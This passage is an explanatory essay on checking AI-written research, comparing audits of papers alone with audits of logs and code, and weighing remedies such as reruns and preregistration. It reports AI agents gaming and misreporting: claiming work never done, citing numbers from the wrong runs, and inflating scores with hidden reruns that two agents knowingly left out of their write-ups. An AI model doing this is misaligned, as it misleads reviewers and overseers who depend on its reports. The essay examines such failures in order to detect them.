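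A better record of the robots' work wouldn't have answered either question, because the furnace could have followed its program perfectly and still produced a known material. Letting outsiders examine the diffraction data helped much more. The A-Lab's inspection software and the software behind its targets both worked from ordered structures, so a second check that considered disordered versions would have been more useful than repeating the first one.

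### Papers with and without their logs

Readers of an AI-written paper often have only the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much difference that makes in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Their experiment is probably the most direct comparison of process evidence with product evidence for AI work.

The researchers took machine-learning projects from two AI systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that a model trained on the same examples later used to test it, and edited the logs to match.

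Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Both times, its instructions described the flaw to look for. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | The system picks easy or unrepresentative tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
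| Data leakage | Test data gets into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | The system reports whichever measure looks best | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | The system tries many versions on the test data and reports the winner | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged 47 percent of the flawed projects and 44 percent of the sound ones, so its verdicts were little better than guesses. When it also saw the logs and code, it flagged 78 percent of the flawed projects and 30 percent of the sound ones. If 20 percent of all projects are flawed, 19 percent of those that pass an audit of the paper alone are still flawed, compared with 7 percent of those that pass when the auditor also sees the logs and code.

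The experiment may slightly overstate how much logs help, because its logs recorded the planted flaws accurately. A system that kept incomplete logs would be harder to catch. The auditor was also a single model from 2025, and automated checkers have improved a lot since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well such checkers find errors in research on government policy. The first reasoning models had a detection rate of about 30 percent. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, one model reached 99 percent on cases with a single error. But even a perfect checker can't detect unreported reruns from the paper alone.

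Sometimes the flaw is visible in the paper itself. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80 percent. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100 percent in two of those runs. It had used a smaller dataset or made up its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. A reader who knew about the flipped labels could have rejected both results without reading the logs.

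Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar gap in 117 computer-science papers written by three AI agents. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When AI reviewers could also open the agents' files, each agent's average fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, though part of this drop may be due to the different reviewers.

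The researchers also compared the papers with the files and found mismatches in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. Newer models have since replaced the ones these agents ran on, but the spread shows that a reader can learn a lot just from knowing which agent wrote a paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on harder problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and set out what a successful one would have to show. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and an AI judge checked the resulting 135 papers against their code and logs. None met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. Most often, the agent had claimed work it never did, misdescribed what its code did, or reported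 numbers that didn't match its own records.

The agents spent 1,943 hours on the research, and the judge spent 63 hours checking it, or about 28 minutes per paper. The 63 hours don't include the time the scientists spent on the conditions, without which the judge would have had much less to check against.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also had the best integrity record of any agent, passing 11 of its own 15 papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the 135 papers. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but it passed twice as many papers. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is.

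Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand to find out what was wrong with the numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. An aircraft supplier would make the same kind of mistake by attaching a genuine mill report to a bracket made from another batch of metal.

Searching the files for a reported number is an unreliable check because files with thousands of results often contain the same digits somewhere. In this study, such a search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also uses the surrounding text to work out which result the author meant. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were correct, but it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the others were also correct. An editor could use it to decide which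 numbers a person should check, but shouldn't treat a missing certificate as a sign of misconduct.

### What the judges could see

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a central question from each of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the subject unusually well, graded the results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

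Grading the finished papers was enough to reject them. One agent had tested a few possible signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Someone who knows the field can see that problem without reading a log of the agent's work.

The study's own team separately read the code and the logs, and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The logs helped clear the agents of dishonesty, but they couldn't have made up for the weak experiments in the papers.

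The judges assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them judge more harshly. However, when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, the AI models' write-ups were misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method, and the researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's didn't help.

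Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless change leaves a model's true score at 50, and luck varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, which looks like progress if the old method was run only once. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The transcripts showed that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

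Owen and Bye therefore needed process evidence to explain the scores, whereas in the other study, reading the papers was enough to reject them. It isn't clear why only one study found misleading reports. The studies used mostly different models, and the agents at Epoch AI had a score to raise, which they could inflate.

### Evaluating the output or the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an AI system's output directly and evaluating the process that produced it, for example by studying how the system was trained and how it behaves on tasks people can check. This is close to the distinction between finished-product inspection and process evidence, but Carlsmith's "process" includes the system itself, much as a welding inspector looks at the welder's qualifications as well as the machine settings.

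If other people can repeat the work, they can check much of it by evaluating the output. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce measurable faults in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, so the agents hadn't just learned to pass one test. Anyone with the hardware can try these methods, so it doesn't matter much how the agents thought of them.

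Other research can only be checked by assessing its arguments. Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page argument that a benchmark for deception measures real dishonesty and not a habit of playing along with the question. More scores on the same benchmark won't settle that. Reviewers can look for gaps in the argument, but if it is persuasive, they may all miss a subtle one. A log might show that the system found a counterexample and left it out, which would be a good reason to reject the argument, but a log with no such omission doesn't make the argument valid. It would be more useful to know how often the system's earlier arguments on similar questions held up once people had settled those questions.

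Some work can be tested decisively only years later. If an AI system designs a coating to protect a steel bridge for 40 years, the bridge's owner has to decide whether to use it long before the 40 years are up. Engineers can speed up the test with heat and salt, but they then have to argue that a few months of exposure is like decades outdoors. They can also check the system's method by asking it to predict how long older coatings lasted.

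That last check can fail if the system already has the answers. Owen and Bye ran into this problem when they tested newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, and its output didn't give the source of the idea. A bridge owner who saw only the predictions could likewise mistake recalled answers for an ability to predict.

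### Four remedies and what they cost

In an independent rerun, someone else runs the original code, while in a replication they redo the study with their own code, data or materials. Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before starting the experiment.

| Remedy | Rough cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A few hours of planning | Changing the question or the measure after seeing the results | Experiments done before registration |
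| Released logs and code | Little to save, more to read | Hidden reruns, leakage and misattributed numbers | Events nobody logged, and poor judgment |
| Independent rerun | The computing cost of the main experiments | Lucky results and invented numbers | Mistakes in the code, which the rerun repeats |
| Replication | Often as much as the original study | Faults in the original code, data or materials | Assumptions that both teams share |

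Preregistration takes little effort, but an agent could easily evade it by running fifty experiments in an afternoon and then registering the one that worked. The log of experiments therefore has to start before the registration. Someone other than the agent can also set the standard in advance, as the scientists did for Lee and colleagues.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inspectable AI for Science* that the record contain at least the model's version and settings, the instructions it received, its outputs and any human edits. They haven't tested whether this catches errors. In their demonstration, they replaced the transcripts with hashes to stay anonymous during review. Reviewers therefore couldn't read the transcripts, though they could later use the hashes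 to confirm that nobody had altered them.

Rerunning the experiment is much easier than rerunning the agent. The same model given the same instructions may produce a completely different study, and its developer may have withdrawn that version. To rerun the experiment, an auditor only needs to run its code. In the example of the useless change, one fresh run would average 50 instead of 51.5, so most of the apparent gain would disappear. But if the code leaked test data into training, the rerun would too, and only someone who read the code or wrote their own would notice.

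Even replication would not have settled whether the A-Lab's compounds were new. A second laboratory that followed the recipe would probably have made the same disordered powder, and could have misidentified it too if it used the same software.

To limit costs, journals could require logs for every paper but rerun only a random tenth. A company that submitted 30 AI-written papers would then have about a 96 percent chance of facing at least one rerun, which gives it a reason to check the papers itself first. A hospital that plans to rely on a single paper should pay for a rerun, because a one-in-ten chance that the journal reran it offers little assurance.

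### People's papers get little checking either

An AI company could object that journals also judge human research mostly from papers, with unimpressive results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that at the conference in Leike's example, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. Human authors also make many numerical mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

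This is a good argument for asking human researchers for more evidence. They were leaking test data into training and reporting only their best results long before AI agents did, and a journal that required logs only from AI agents would keep missing those errors in human work.

Human research is subject to checks beyond peer review, which weakens the argument for asking less of AI. A scientist who invents data can lose their career, and coauthors or students may notice something odd during the work. Human papers also take a long time to write, which limits how many bad ones reach reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one system that writes papers for about $15 each and another that finished one every 2.3 hours. A developer can submit dozens of papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

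A high volume of weak papers also makes each acceptance less informative. The automated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested would have accepted 76 percent of the papers a human conference accepted and 52 percent of those it rejected. At those rates, if half of all submissions are good, about 59 percent of the papers the reviewer accepts will be good. If a surge in AI papers reduces the good ones to a tenth of submissions, the figure drops to 14 percent, even though the reviewer has not changed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science.

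A journal's request for logs is also much easier to meet for an agent's operator, who can save them automatically, than for a chemist, who can't provide a transcript of six months in the laboratory.
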